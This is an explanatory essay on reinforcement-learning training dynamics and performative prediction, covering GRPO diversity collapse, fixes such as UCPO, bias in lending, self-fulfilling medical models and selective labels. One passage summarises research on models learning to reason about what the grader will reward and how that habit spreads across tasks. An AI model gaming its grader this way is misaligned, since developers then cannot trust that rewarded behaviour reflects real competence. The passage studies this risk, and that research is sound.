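Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar think diversity is at risk under GRPO. In their account, nothing systematically moves the ratio away from 4 or back towards it, so each group of samples shifts it slightly up or down at random. They compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene that doesn't affect survival can spread through a population or vanish from it by chance. In the textbook version of drift, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. Trigonometry starts with 80 per cent of the correct solutions, so it would end up as the only method in about four runs out of five, and coordinates would in the other. Real training may stop before either method takes over, since GRPO makes no updates on questions the model always gets right.

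Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to Pólya's urn, but the analogy fits this account better than their own. In Pólya's urn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. The more common colour gains more balls, but only in proportion to the number it already has, so its expected share of the urn stays the same. The urn settles at a random mixture instead of approaching a single colour. For the collapse that Lochab and colleagues describe, the likeliest right answer has to gain more than its proportional share, as it does under the plain gradient.

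Even under the replicator equation, some training methods change the ratio between correct solutions. In STaR, an older method, a model generates solutions, the developer keeps those that reach the correct answer, and the model then trains on them as if someone else had written them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give each correct solution a score that rises with its probability. The log-ratio of two correct solutions then grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, as it does for GRPO in the other theory, and one solution ends up with all the probability. This result also depends on how the developer trains the model. If the model kept training on a very large collection of its own correct solutions until it reproduced them in the same proportions, it would use trigonometry 80 per cent of the time and coordinates 20 per cent, the ratio it began with.

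For DPO, the method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, they derive the opposite result. A reply's score falls as the reply becomes more likely, so the preferred replies move towards equal probability. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Ren and Sutherland, in which DPO made nearly all the tracked replies less likely and moved the probability to the model's top choice. Both could be true, because the preferred replies can become closer in probability while all of them lose probability to other outputs. Still, the derived result is of little use for predicting how varied a model's actual output will be after DPO.

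### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add to the objective a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this version of RLVR and traces diversity collapse to two biases.

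They work from the best possible policy under the penalised objective, which has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The setup is also realistic in that the training program starts without a list of correct answers. It samples answers from the starting model, checks them with a verifier, and gives a reward of 1 only to the correct answers it has found.

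Their first proposition describes a *selection bias*: the more likely a correct answer is at the start, the more likely training is to raise its probability. Training can reward an answer only if it appears among the samples. In the triangle example, a group of 8 samples misses trigonometry less than 2 per cent of the time but misses coordinates 43 per cent of the time. If β is 1 and the group contains trigonometry but not coordinates, the new probabilities are 0.64 for trigonometry and 0.06 for coordinates, which raises the ratio between them from 4 to almost 11.

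The other proposition describes a *reinforcement bias*. If training has found every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had at the start. This leaves their relative shares unchanged, although Gai and colleagues say that it sharpens the distribution because likelier answers get bigger boosts. With β at 1, trigonometry goes from 0.40 to 0.58 and coordinates from 0.10 to 0.15. Trigonometry gains four times as much because it started four times as likely, and that ratio stays the same. The measure of diversity that Gai and colleagues define for correct answers doesn't change either, because it depends only on how those answers share their total. So in this theory the concentration comes from the selection bias, which arises when sampling misses correct answers.

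The same formula shows that once training has found all the correct answers, the best policy has exactly the same ratios between them as the starting model, whatever the value of β. If the plain gradient or bad luck has pushed the ratio up to 10, the penalty pulls it back towards 4, but never below 4. A heavy penalty limits learning: with β at 1, the best policy in the triangle example is right only 73 per cent of the time. A light penalty allows almost perfect accuracy but does less to counter the effect of repeated updates. Lochab and colleagues left the penalty out of their analysis and experiments, so the collapse they describe occurs when nothing ties the model to its starting point.

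### Paying more for the rarer answer

The reward does not depend on how correct answers share their probability, so an obvious remedy is to make it favour a particular division. Lochab and colleagues propose an even split, arguing that it is the safest if circumstances change. If one of the two triangle methods became unusable, a model that used them 80 and 20 per cent of the time could have only 20 per cent of its probability on the remaining method, whereas an even split would always leave 50 per cent. They prove that no other policy does as well in the worst case.

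Their second justification uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. They say that if the objective includes a small enough bonus for entropy, the best policy is spread evenly over the correct answers and never gives a wrong one. The exact solution is spread evenly over the correct answers, but it also leaves each wrong answer a tiny probability. With a bonus weight of 0.1, a wrong answer is about 0.00005 times as likely as a right one, so the error hardly matters in practice.

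Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a penalty for an uneven split among the correct answers. In practice it keeps the total advantage that GRPO would give to a group's correct answers but divides it differently. It shares part equally among the correct samples and the rest in inverse proportion to each sample's probability. Suppose a group contains four correct solutions by trigonometry and one by coordinates, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 as before. GRPO would give each of the five a fifth of the credit. If UCPO splits the credit equally between the two rules, the solution by coordinates gets 35 per cent and each of the others gets about 16 per cent.

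An ordinary entropy bonus is a simpler way to encourage variety, but Lochab and colleagues found it less reliable. It applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so it can make mistakes more likely. They also show that its effect on each answer is weighted by that answer's current probability, so it does little to raise the probability of rare answers, where an increase is most needed. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, by contrast, an entropy bonus shrinks every log-ratio at the same rate, however rare the answers are. This repeats the disagreement about GRPO, and it arises because the replicator equation has removed the weighting by probability.

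Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which they trained on 10,000 competition mathematics problems. They measured *pass@1*, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and *pass@64*, the chance that at least one of 64 is. A model whose answers have lost variety tends to do well on pass@1 and badly on pass@64, because its 64 samples repeat the same approach. The table gives averages over five sets of test problems.

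| Model | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3 to 5 points over GRPO for all three models, but lowered pass@1 by 2 points for the smallest. The correct solutions also had less mathematics in common, with the average share of a solution's expressions that didn't occur in the others rising from 0.18 to 0.22. The largest gain on any one test was 13 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so this amounts to four more solved. For each model, the best of five other remedies for collapse came within a point of UCPO on pass@64. The results are good evidence that GRPO loses variety that a small change could keep,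 but weaker evidence that the four-step argument explains why, since methods based on other explanations helped almost as much.

Gai and colleagues' remedy, *differential smoothing*, makes a similar change for a model with a KL penalty. It subtracts γ times the logarithm of a correct answer's starting probability from that answer's reward. The logarithm is more negative for rarer answers, so they get a bigger bonus. Wrong answers get no bonus. If one correct answer starts out 4 times as likely as another, the formula for the best policy under the new reward makes it 4 to the power of 1 − γ/β times as likely. This ratio is 2 if γ is half of β, and 1 if they are equal. If γ is larger than β, the rarer answer ends up more likely.

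All of this works only on answers that appear in a sample. UCPO can give extra credit to a solution by coordinates only if the group contains one. It also can't distinguish a rare method from a rare wording of a common one, because it uses the probability of the whole text. To address this, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a term that penalises a policy for concentrating on similar solutions. They prove that, together with an entropy bonus, this term makes training converge to a single policy that keeps some probability on every solution. Someone still has to decide which solutions count as similar.

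### Which traits spread when some earn more than others

So far every correct answer has earned the same reward. In practice some habits lead to correct answers more often than others, and then the reward is no longer indifferent. The replicator equation gives a neat formula for this case. If some of a model's answers have a certain trait, such as checking the result at the end, the share of answers with that trait changes at the rate:

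share × (1 − share) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose 10 per cent of answers include a final check, and 60 per cent of those are right, against 50 per cent of the rest. Checking then spreads, starting at a rate of 0.009. If both groups were equally accurate, the rate would be zero. A trait can therefore spread without causing success, as long as it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

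*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research in December 2026, gives a more general account of this, called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. Researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, worked with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They want to know why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and above all which features of the training make undesirable ones more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. Their framework quantifies these pressures, and they checked it on several training setups.

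The earlier, separate blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study the habit of reasoning about how to earn reward. In each training task, the model being trained can earn reward in two ways. It can reason about what the grader will reward, which is rare at first but earns more, or it can use skills specific to the task. Reinforcement makes the grader-focused reasoning more common, but it also improves the specific skills. If those skills improve quickly enough, the grader-focused reasoning loses its advantage before it becomes common.

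The number of different tasks can determine whether grader-focused reasoning or task-specific skills come to dominate. If the reasoning carries over from one task to the next and the skills don't, each extra task speeds up the growth of the reasoning alone. In simulations, *Physics of RL* finds that even an extremely rare trait can take over if there are enough different tasks, and that rarer traits need more tasks. It warns against taking the details seriously. For example, the toy model treats the two ways of earning reward as separate, but being good at a task may also make it easier to please the grader. One reader objected that the model ignores the difficulty of learning many separate skills, which should favour a general strategy even more.

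In these models, the likeliest answer does not always win. When two answers receive about the same reward, the one that starts out more likely wins. But a rare trait can overtake a common one if it receives noticeably more reward and the model samples it often enough. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, focuses on the initial advantage and includes "rich-get-richer" effects among the ways a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result. For this reason, Geodesic concentrates on the traits a model has acquired by the time reinforcement learning begins.

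### A biased route to a correct answer

The same mathematics applies to social bias with little change. Suppose a language model reads old loan applications and predicts which borrowers defaulted, and an answer key holds the true outcomes. For a particular applicant, the model can reach "default" from her postcode or by working through her income and debts. If she did default, both routes earn a reward of 1, so the reward does nothing to counter a bias towards the postcode. If the model's earlier training on human writing has made the postcode route four times as likely, that route is in the same position as trigonometry. With plain gradient updates, its lead grows, so training amplifies the bias. Under the replicator equation, or with a KL penalty and complete sampling, the ratio stays at 4 on average, so training perpetuates the bias.

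The reward works against the postcode route on applications where it gives the wrong answer, but a head start can still outweigh better accuracy for a while. Suppose the model uses the postcode route 60 per cent of the time and that route is right in 80 per cent of cases. It uses the income route 10 per cent of the time, and that route is always right. The remaining 30 per cent of its attempts follow confused reasoning that always fails. The average reward is 0.58. In one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1, the logit of the postcode route rises by 0.13 and that of the income route by only 0.04, so the less accurate route extends its lead. The income route starts to catch up only when the confused attempts have nearly disappeared. Under the replicator equation, the logits rise by 0.22 and 0.42 respectively, so the income route gains on the postcode route from the first step. The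 two theories therefore disagree about whether early training strengthens or weakens a bias that somewhat reduces accuracy.

Variety across tasks could weaken or strengthen a model's reliance on a shortcut. More varied loan applications give the postcode route more chances to fail. But a model can also use a stereotype across tasks as different as assessing loans, job applications and medical notes. If the stereotype gives the right answer slightly more often than the alternatives in many of these tasks, it has the kind of advantage that spreads in *Physics of RL*, where what the model learns in one task carries over to the others.

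The remedies for collapse would help only partly, because they don't distinguish stereotypes from other routes to a correct answer. UCPO pushes a model towards an even split among those routes. It would reduce a postcode route with 80 per cent of the correct solutions towards 50 and no further, and it would increase the share of a stereotype that started at 5 per cent. It would, however, keep the income route in use. If banks later changed how they lend and postcode stopped predicting default, a model that had collapsed as in the triangle example would be using income in only about 3 per cent of its attempts, and would have to relearn most of what it could once do.

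## Theory of predictions that shape or hide the outcomes they are scored on

A bank acts on its model's predictions, so a prediction can change the outcome it is later scored on, or keep anyone from seeing that outcome. The calculations so far have left out both effects by treating the bank's repayment records as something the predictions can't affect.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a way to describe predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which it calls *performative*. Ordinary training theory assumes that the data come from a fixed population. In this framework the population depends on the model, because people and outcomes change once a bank or a platform acts on the model's predictions. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces.

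A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. A bank can check stability by retraining on its current records and seeing whether it gets the same model back. To check optimality, the bank would have to know how borrowers would behave under models it has never used.

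The paper's example is a biased coin, but the same reasoning applies to loans. Suppose that when everyone pays the same interest, 60 per cent of borrowers in one postcode repay and 40 per cent in another. The bank's model predicts repayment rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. The bank sets interest based on these predictions, which changes the actual rates to 0.6 + 0.3θ and 0.4 − 0.3θ. A model trained on the old records has a θ of 0.1. Once the bank acts on it, 63 per cent of borrowers in the first postcode repay, so retraining raises θ to 0.13, then to 0.139, and eventually to 0.143. The model now predicts 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, which match the actual repayment rates, so nothing in the data gives the bank a reason to change it. But the bank's interest rates have widened the gap between the postcodes from 20 points to almost 29.

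The optimal model in this example has a θ of 0.25, which widens the gap further. It predicts rates of 75 and 25 per cent, while the real rates are 67.5 and 32.5. Its mean squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230), because it moves the rates in both postcodes further from 50 per cent, and lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between *learning*, which means fitting existing conditions, and *steering*, which means moving them to where prediction is easier. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the optimal model is worse than the stable one for borrowers in the second postcode.

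Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε limits how far the population shifts when the model's parameters change, β limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ is the least curvature of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example this ratio is 0.3, so a few rounds bring the model close to the stable one. If predictions influence people too strongly to meet this condition, or the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining can fail to converge.

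Cut-offs cause particular trouble because a tiny change in a prediction can greatly change a person's prospects, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss an extreme case in which an outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A developer who retrains on the latest data gets predictions that alternate between 0 and 1 forever, because no single prediction is stable.

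Farina and Perdomo get around this by allowing a random mixture of models. Some learning methods have *no regret*, meaning that their average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that if a developer uses such a method and then picks at random among all the models it has produced, the mixture is close to stable, however people respond to predictions. In the example, retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest is enough. The predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and settle around one half. Farina and Perdomo take this as a reason why common training methods prevent runaway loops. That is true of loops in which the model keeps changing, but the loop in the loan example also ended in a stable model, and it still widened the gap between two postcodes by almost half.

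### A forecast that always comes true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts would defeat themselves because people would react to them. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct forecast exists as long as the outcome changes continuously with it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square, with both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

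This didn't tell forecasters how to find the point, and it didn't cover cut-offs, where the curve has a break. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves both problems. The proof shows how to make forecasts *calibrated*, which means, for example, that the event happens in 30 per cent of the cases given a 30 per cent forecast, both overall and within each group on a list chosen in advance. The forecaster first makes a long series of predictions, choosing each so that past errors on similar cases roughly cancel out. For each new case, the forecaster then picks at random one of the prediction rules used in the series. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of predictions in the series. This works however outcomes respond, provided that predictions change only outcomes and not people's features.

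Perdomo then shows that such a forecast can be nearly worthless. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more makes forecasts that are stable and almost perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time. Yet their mean squared error is 0.25, about the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen only 1 per cent of the time, and the error would be 0.01.

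A forecast of 100 per cent would be just as accurate, because the event would then happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event is repayment, a bank that cares only about prediction error has no reason to prefer the forecast that leads nearly everyone to repay over the one that leads nearly everyone to default. Perdomo concludes that calibration is too weak a goal and that good predictors should steer outcomes. The example suggests that whoever steers them also needs a view about which outcome is better.

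### A harmful model whose score improves

In medicine, a prediction can lead to deaths that then make it look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues study hospitals that predict an outcome for each patient and treat only those whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. They call a model *harmful* if some group of patients does worse than under the hospital's previous policy, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital acts on its predictions.

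AUC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the model gave a higher prediction to a randomly chosen patient who survived than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on whether the predicted percentages are right.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre reserves it for patients who are likely to live longest, and trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it was helping.

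Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive if they all receive it and 20 if none do.

- While the centre treats everyone, 60 per cent of the survivors have slow tumours and 60 per cent of the dead have fast ones. The model ranks a random pair correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48, so its AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.
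- Once the centre stops treating fast tumours, 75 per cent of the survivors have slow tumours and two-thirds of the dead have fast ones. The model ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.50 and ties with probability 0.42, so its AUC is 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71.

Twenty more people have died, and the model's score has gone up because they did.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' main theorem covers a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. It assumes that the hospital now treats only one of the two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the treatment never hurts and the hospital gives it to the patients with the best prospects, the model is always self-fulfilling. Either the better-off group gains the treatment or the worse-off group loses it, and both changes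 widen the gap that the model predicts. The model is also harmful if the group that loses the treatment was benefiting from it. These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so even an excellent validation study before the model's introduction cannot rule out such harm.

A model's score can also fall because its predictions helped patients. Suppose a model identifies one group with a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and another with a 20 per cent risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves its risk. Both groups now have the same risk, so the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would drop it, although doctors were using it to prevent 20 heart attacks for every 100 people treated. To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital needs to know whom it treated before, as the next table shows.

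| What the model predicts | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (treat those with good prospects) | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival (treat those with good prospects) | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack (treat those at high risk) | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack (treat those at high risk) | No one | Harm | Benefit |

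A calibration check gives a better warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20 per cent of those patients now survive, so comparing the two numbers would expose the problem. More generally, a second theorem shows that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after the hospital acts on it only if, for every group, the treatment either hasn't changed or makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has therefore changed nobody's outcome.

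This warning disappears if the centre retrains on its new records. The second model predicts 20 per cent survival for fast tumours, the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy, and 20 per cent of these patients survive, so the model is now calibrated and performatively stable. The theorem still holds, because deploying the second model changed nothing. Deploying the first model caused the harm, so an audit that starts with the second will miss it.

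The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and real models use many features in hospitals whose earlier policies were less uniform. But in simulations with a range of ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues often found models that were both harmful and self-fulfilling, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors also use prognostic scores in much this way for small-cell lung cancer, to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment expected to be futile. The surest test of whether a model helps is to give it to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that guidance from American and European medicines regulators focuses on monitoring predictive performance instead.

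### When retraining forgets where it started

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion than the discussion so far, in which retraining seems to confirm whatever a model has brought about. Suppose the average outcome for a case is αf* + βf, where *f* is the current prediction and *f\** is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. α is the strength of the signal, and β is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

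The developer retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, which keeps predictions small. The best new prediction for each case is its average outcome divided by 1 + δ:

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

Each round therefore multiplies the influence of the starting model by β/(1 + δ). If this factor is between −1 and 1, that influence shrinks towards zero and the predictions settle at αf*/(1 + δ − β), which is proportional to the signal. If β is 0.9 and there is no penalty, 35 per cent of the initial error is left after 10 rounds and half a per cent after 50. So if clicks depend 90 per cent on a platform's ranking and 10 per cent on the quality of the item, the platform will still end up ranking by quality after enough retraining.

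The earlier convergence theorem required the model's influence to be weak. If the developer chooses a large enough penalty, the predictions converge however strong that influence is. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also makes them converge, for any positive feedback. With either method, the predictions may be too large or too small, but they rank cases correctly.

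The same arithmetic applies to language models that train partly on text written by earlier versions. If 10 per cent of the training text in each round is new human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth per round, so 22 rounds remove 90 per cent of it. The gap closes much more slowly if all the old text is kept. If each round adds a batch with the same 10 per cent share of human writing to a pool that started at the size of one batch, Hardt's formula implies that removing 90 per cent of the gap takes about 15 billion rounds.

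For the bank, the result means that an error about a postcode should fade if it exists only in the first model. This requires that the outcome (or, in another version of the proof, its log-odds) changes linearly with the prediction, that there is enough data for chance errors not to matter, and that the model keeps receiving outcomes for every kind of case.

Even then, a signal that doesn't depend on the model can be unfair. If past segregation has left one postcode with a higher default rate, that difference existed before the model and is part of the stable signal. Retraining will detect this difference and, with β at 0.5 and no penalty, double it.

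The result about ranking has a further condition, which is that the feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt also works out what happens when it isn't. With no penalty, each case then settles at its own signal divided by 1 − β. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers would default in each of two postcodes if the model had no influence, so that the signal is 0.1 in both. In the first postcode most people have savings and can absorb some extra interest, so β is 0.5. In the second they can't, and β is 0.8. If the predictions start at zero, retraining takes them through these values:

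| Postcode | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (β = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Second (β = 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.50 |

The bank ends up predicting default rates of 20 per cent in one postcode and 50 per cent in the other, and both predictions are correct. The loop has created a 30-point gap between two groups that were equally good risks to begin with. A penalty reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. With the penalty weight δ at 1, the predictions settle at 6.7 and 8.3 per cent, well below the real default rates of 13.3 and 16.7 per cent.

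The bank could measure the feedback from its own predictions, because Hardt proves that three consecutive models are enough to calculate its strength if nothing else changes. In the second postcode, the prediction rises by 0.08 after Round 1 and by 0.064 after Round 2, a ratio of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the Round 1 prediction of 0.10 from the Round 2 prediction of 0.18 leaves the signal, 0.10. The same calculation for the first postcode also gives 0.10. In practice, a loan takes years to repay or default, and the economy changes in the meantime, so the ratio combines the model's effect with the effects of those other changes.

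A designer can also use feedback to close a gap between groups. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, return to the COMPAS dispute, in which equal error rates and equally meaningful scores conflict because the groups reoffend at different rates. If people respond to how a system classifies them, the system partly shapes their behaviour. Penn and Patty prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a designer who can adjust the fines or rewards attached to each classification can equalise the groups' behaviour and satisfy both standards. However, two people with the same classification may then face different penalties because they belong to different groups.

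### What a refusal leaves out of the record

Hardt's result doesn't apply to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, because the bank no longer sees outcomes for every kind of applicant. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, a label being a recorded outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as past decisions leaving the true outcomes of some cases unrecorded. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases him, and a hospital learns a diagnosis only if a doctor orders the test.

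A classifier's weights change only in response to an observed error. If a bank using the classifier wrongly grants a loan, the borrower defaults and the classifier lowers the weights that favoured her. If the bank wrongly refuses a loan, it never learns that the applicant would have repaid, so the weights that counted against her don't change. This one-sided feedback therefore corrects excessive optimism about a group but not excessive pessimism.

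Suppose a bank breaks even when 70 per cent of borrowers repay. It starts with five loans in each postcode and keeps lending there only while at least 70 per cent of the loans so far have been repaid. In a postcode where 80 per cent of people would repay, there is a 26 per cent chance that three or fewer of the first five borrowers repay. The bank then stops lending there, so its record for that postcode never changes. In a postcode where only 60 per cent would repay, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least four of the first five repay. The bank then keeps lending, and its losses will probably reveal the mistake.

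The danger is greatest for groups with few records. If the bank made 50 loans in the good postcode before its first decision, the chance of wrongly abandoning that postcode would be 3 per cent instead of 26.

Retraining can make a model's predictions worse even when they have no effect on outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using a deliberately simple example in which every loan applicant would repay. A single feature is 1 for a tenth of the applicants and −1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a weight that can't be negative, so it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. With complete records, the best weight is 0, which gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of repaying. But if the weight starts even slightly above 0, the bank lends only to the first group. All of them repay, and retraining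 on their records pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. If that value is 5, the model gives the other nine-tenths of applicants, who would also have repaid, a less than 1 per cent chance of repaying.

The missing outcomes also hide the bias from anyone who audits the bank. Suppose 100 people in each of two postcodes would repay, and the bank lends to 90 of them in one and 40 in the other. The bank has approved 90 per cent of good borrowers in the first postcode and 40 per cent in the second. But an auditor can identify good borrowers only among people who got a loan and repaid it, so the records show 100 per cent in both postcodes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure such disparities only among accepted people. The overall approval rate doesn't have this problem, because an auditor can count refusals without knowing how the loans would have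 turned out.

Lenders' usual remedy is *reject inference*, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that extrapolate from accepted applicants or give some of them extra weight. These can work if the bank has accepted at least a few people like those it refused. If it has accepted none, there is nobody to weight more heavily, and any extrapolation relies on the model whose refusals are in question. De-Arteaga and colleagues also argue that standard corrections for selection often fail, even if the records include everything that influenced the decisions. They propose learning from human experts instead, where their decisions are consistent enough to substitute for the missing outcomes. That would be risky if the experts shared a prejudice, because their decisions would then be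 consistent but wrong.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious way for the bank to account for the applicants it refused. If applicants with similar features have similar chances of repaying, data on accepted applicants set upper and lower limits on each refused applicant's chance. The bank then trains its model against the worst case within those limits. In a simulation based on American credit scores, this method came closer than any rival to the model that complete records would have produced. Retraining on accepted applicants alone did worse, and reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. But the method requires the bank to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to another, and records of accepted applicants can't establish that. In most tests the researchers supplied the true value. When they estimated it instead, they used a small group of applicants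 whom the simulated bank had accepted at random.

### Exploration

Accepting some people in order to learn about them is called *exploration*. Its theory comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each time the gambler plays the machine that has paid best so far, they miss a chance to learn whether another is better. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record can abandon the best machine after an unlucky start.

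Komiyama and Noda (2020) apply this to hiring in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*. In their model, firms take turns hiring one worker each. They see the candidates' characteristics, such as exam scores and references, but learn a worker's skill only after hiring them. All firms share their records, none is prejudiced, and each hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The workers belong to two groups, and skill depends on characteristics in the same way in both. The firms don't know this and estimate the relationship separately for each group, which is a sensible precaution if, for instance, referees write differently about men and women.

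The first few minority hires may, by bad luck, perform worse than their characteristics suggested. Firms then underestimate the whole group, hire no one from it, and so collect no data that could correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this *perpetual underestimation*.

Whether the underestimation persists depends on how many candidates each group has. If every firm sees one candidate from each group, some firm will eventually see a majority candidate weak enough that it hires the underestimated minority candidate instead, and her performance improves the estimate. But if there are many majority candidates for each minority one, the best of them almost always looks stronger than the minority candidate, so firms rarely hire from the minority group and the estimate can stay too low. In the case that has been proven, with a single characteristic and 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates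 for each minority one are enough to give perpetual underestimation a substantial probability.

This is inefficient as well as unfair, since the groups are equally skilled and firms regularly pass over the best candidate. No firm has a reason to act differently, because it would bear the risk of an unfamiliar hire while later firms got most of the benefit. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy. The government makes an optimistic but plausible estimate of each candidate's skill, given the limited data on similar candidates, and pays the firm the difference between that and the ordinary estimate. As data accumulate, the two estimates converge and the subsidy shrinks. The government can end it once there are enough records for ordinary hiring to keep correcting the estimates, and the total cost then hardly grows with the number of hires.

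Komiyama and Noda are less sure about the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. An interview can reveal strengths that a written application doesn't, but it may also take a place from a better majority candidate. They think the rule works best as a temporary measure.

Their assumption that the groups are identical makes exploration unusually easy to justify. If the groups differ, better information may confirm the gap, and the fair choice may no longer be the efficient one. But the model also leaves out the possibility that workers who expect rejection invest less in their skills, which would make underestimation more harmful. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic research, describes similar *learning traps* in markets that rely on ratings. It also reports that Li, Raymond and Bergman, who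 study hiring as a bandit problem, find that exploration can make decisions both more efficient and more equitable.

A bank has more reason to explore than a firm in this model, because the bank will make later loans itself. Suppose it has abandoned the good postcode from the earlier example after three of five borrowers repaid. Another 50 loans there would have a 94 per cent chance of raising the overall repayment rate above 70 per cent, at which point lending would resume. If instead only 60 per cent of borrowers in the postcode repay, the bank can expect about five defaults too many to break even on those 50 loans, and some borrowers will be left with debts they can't pay.

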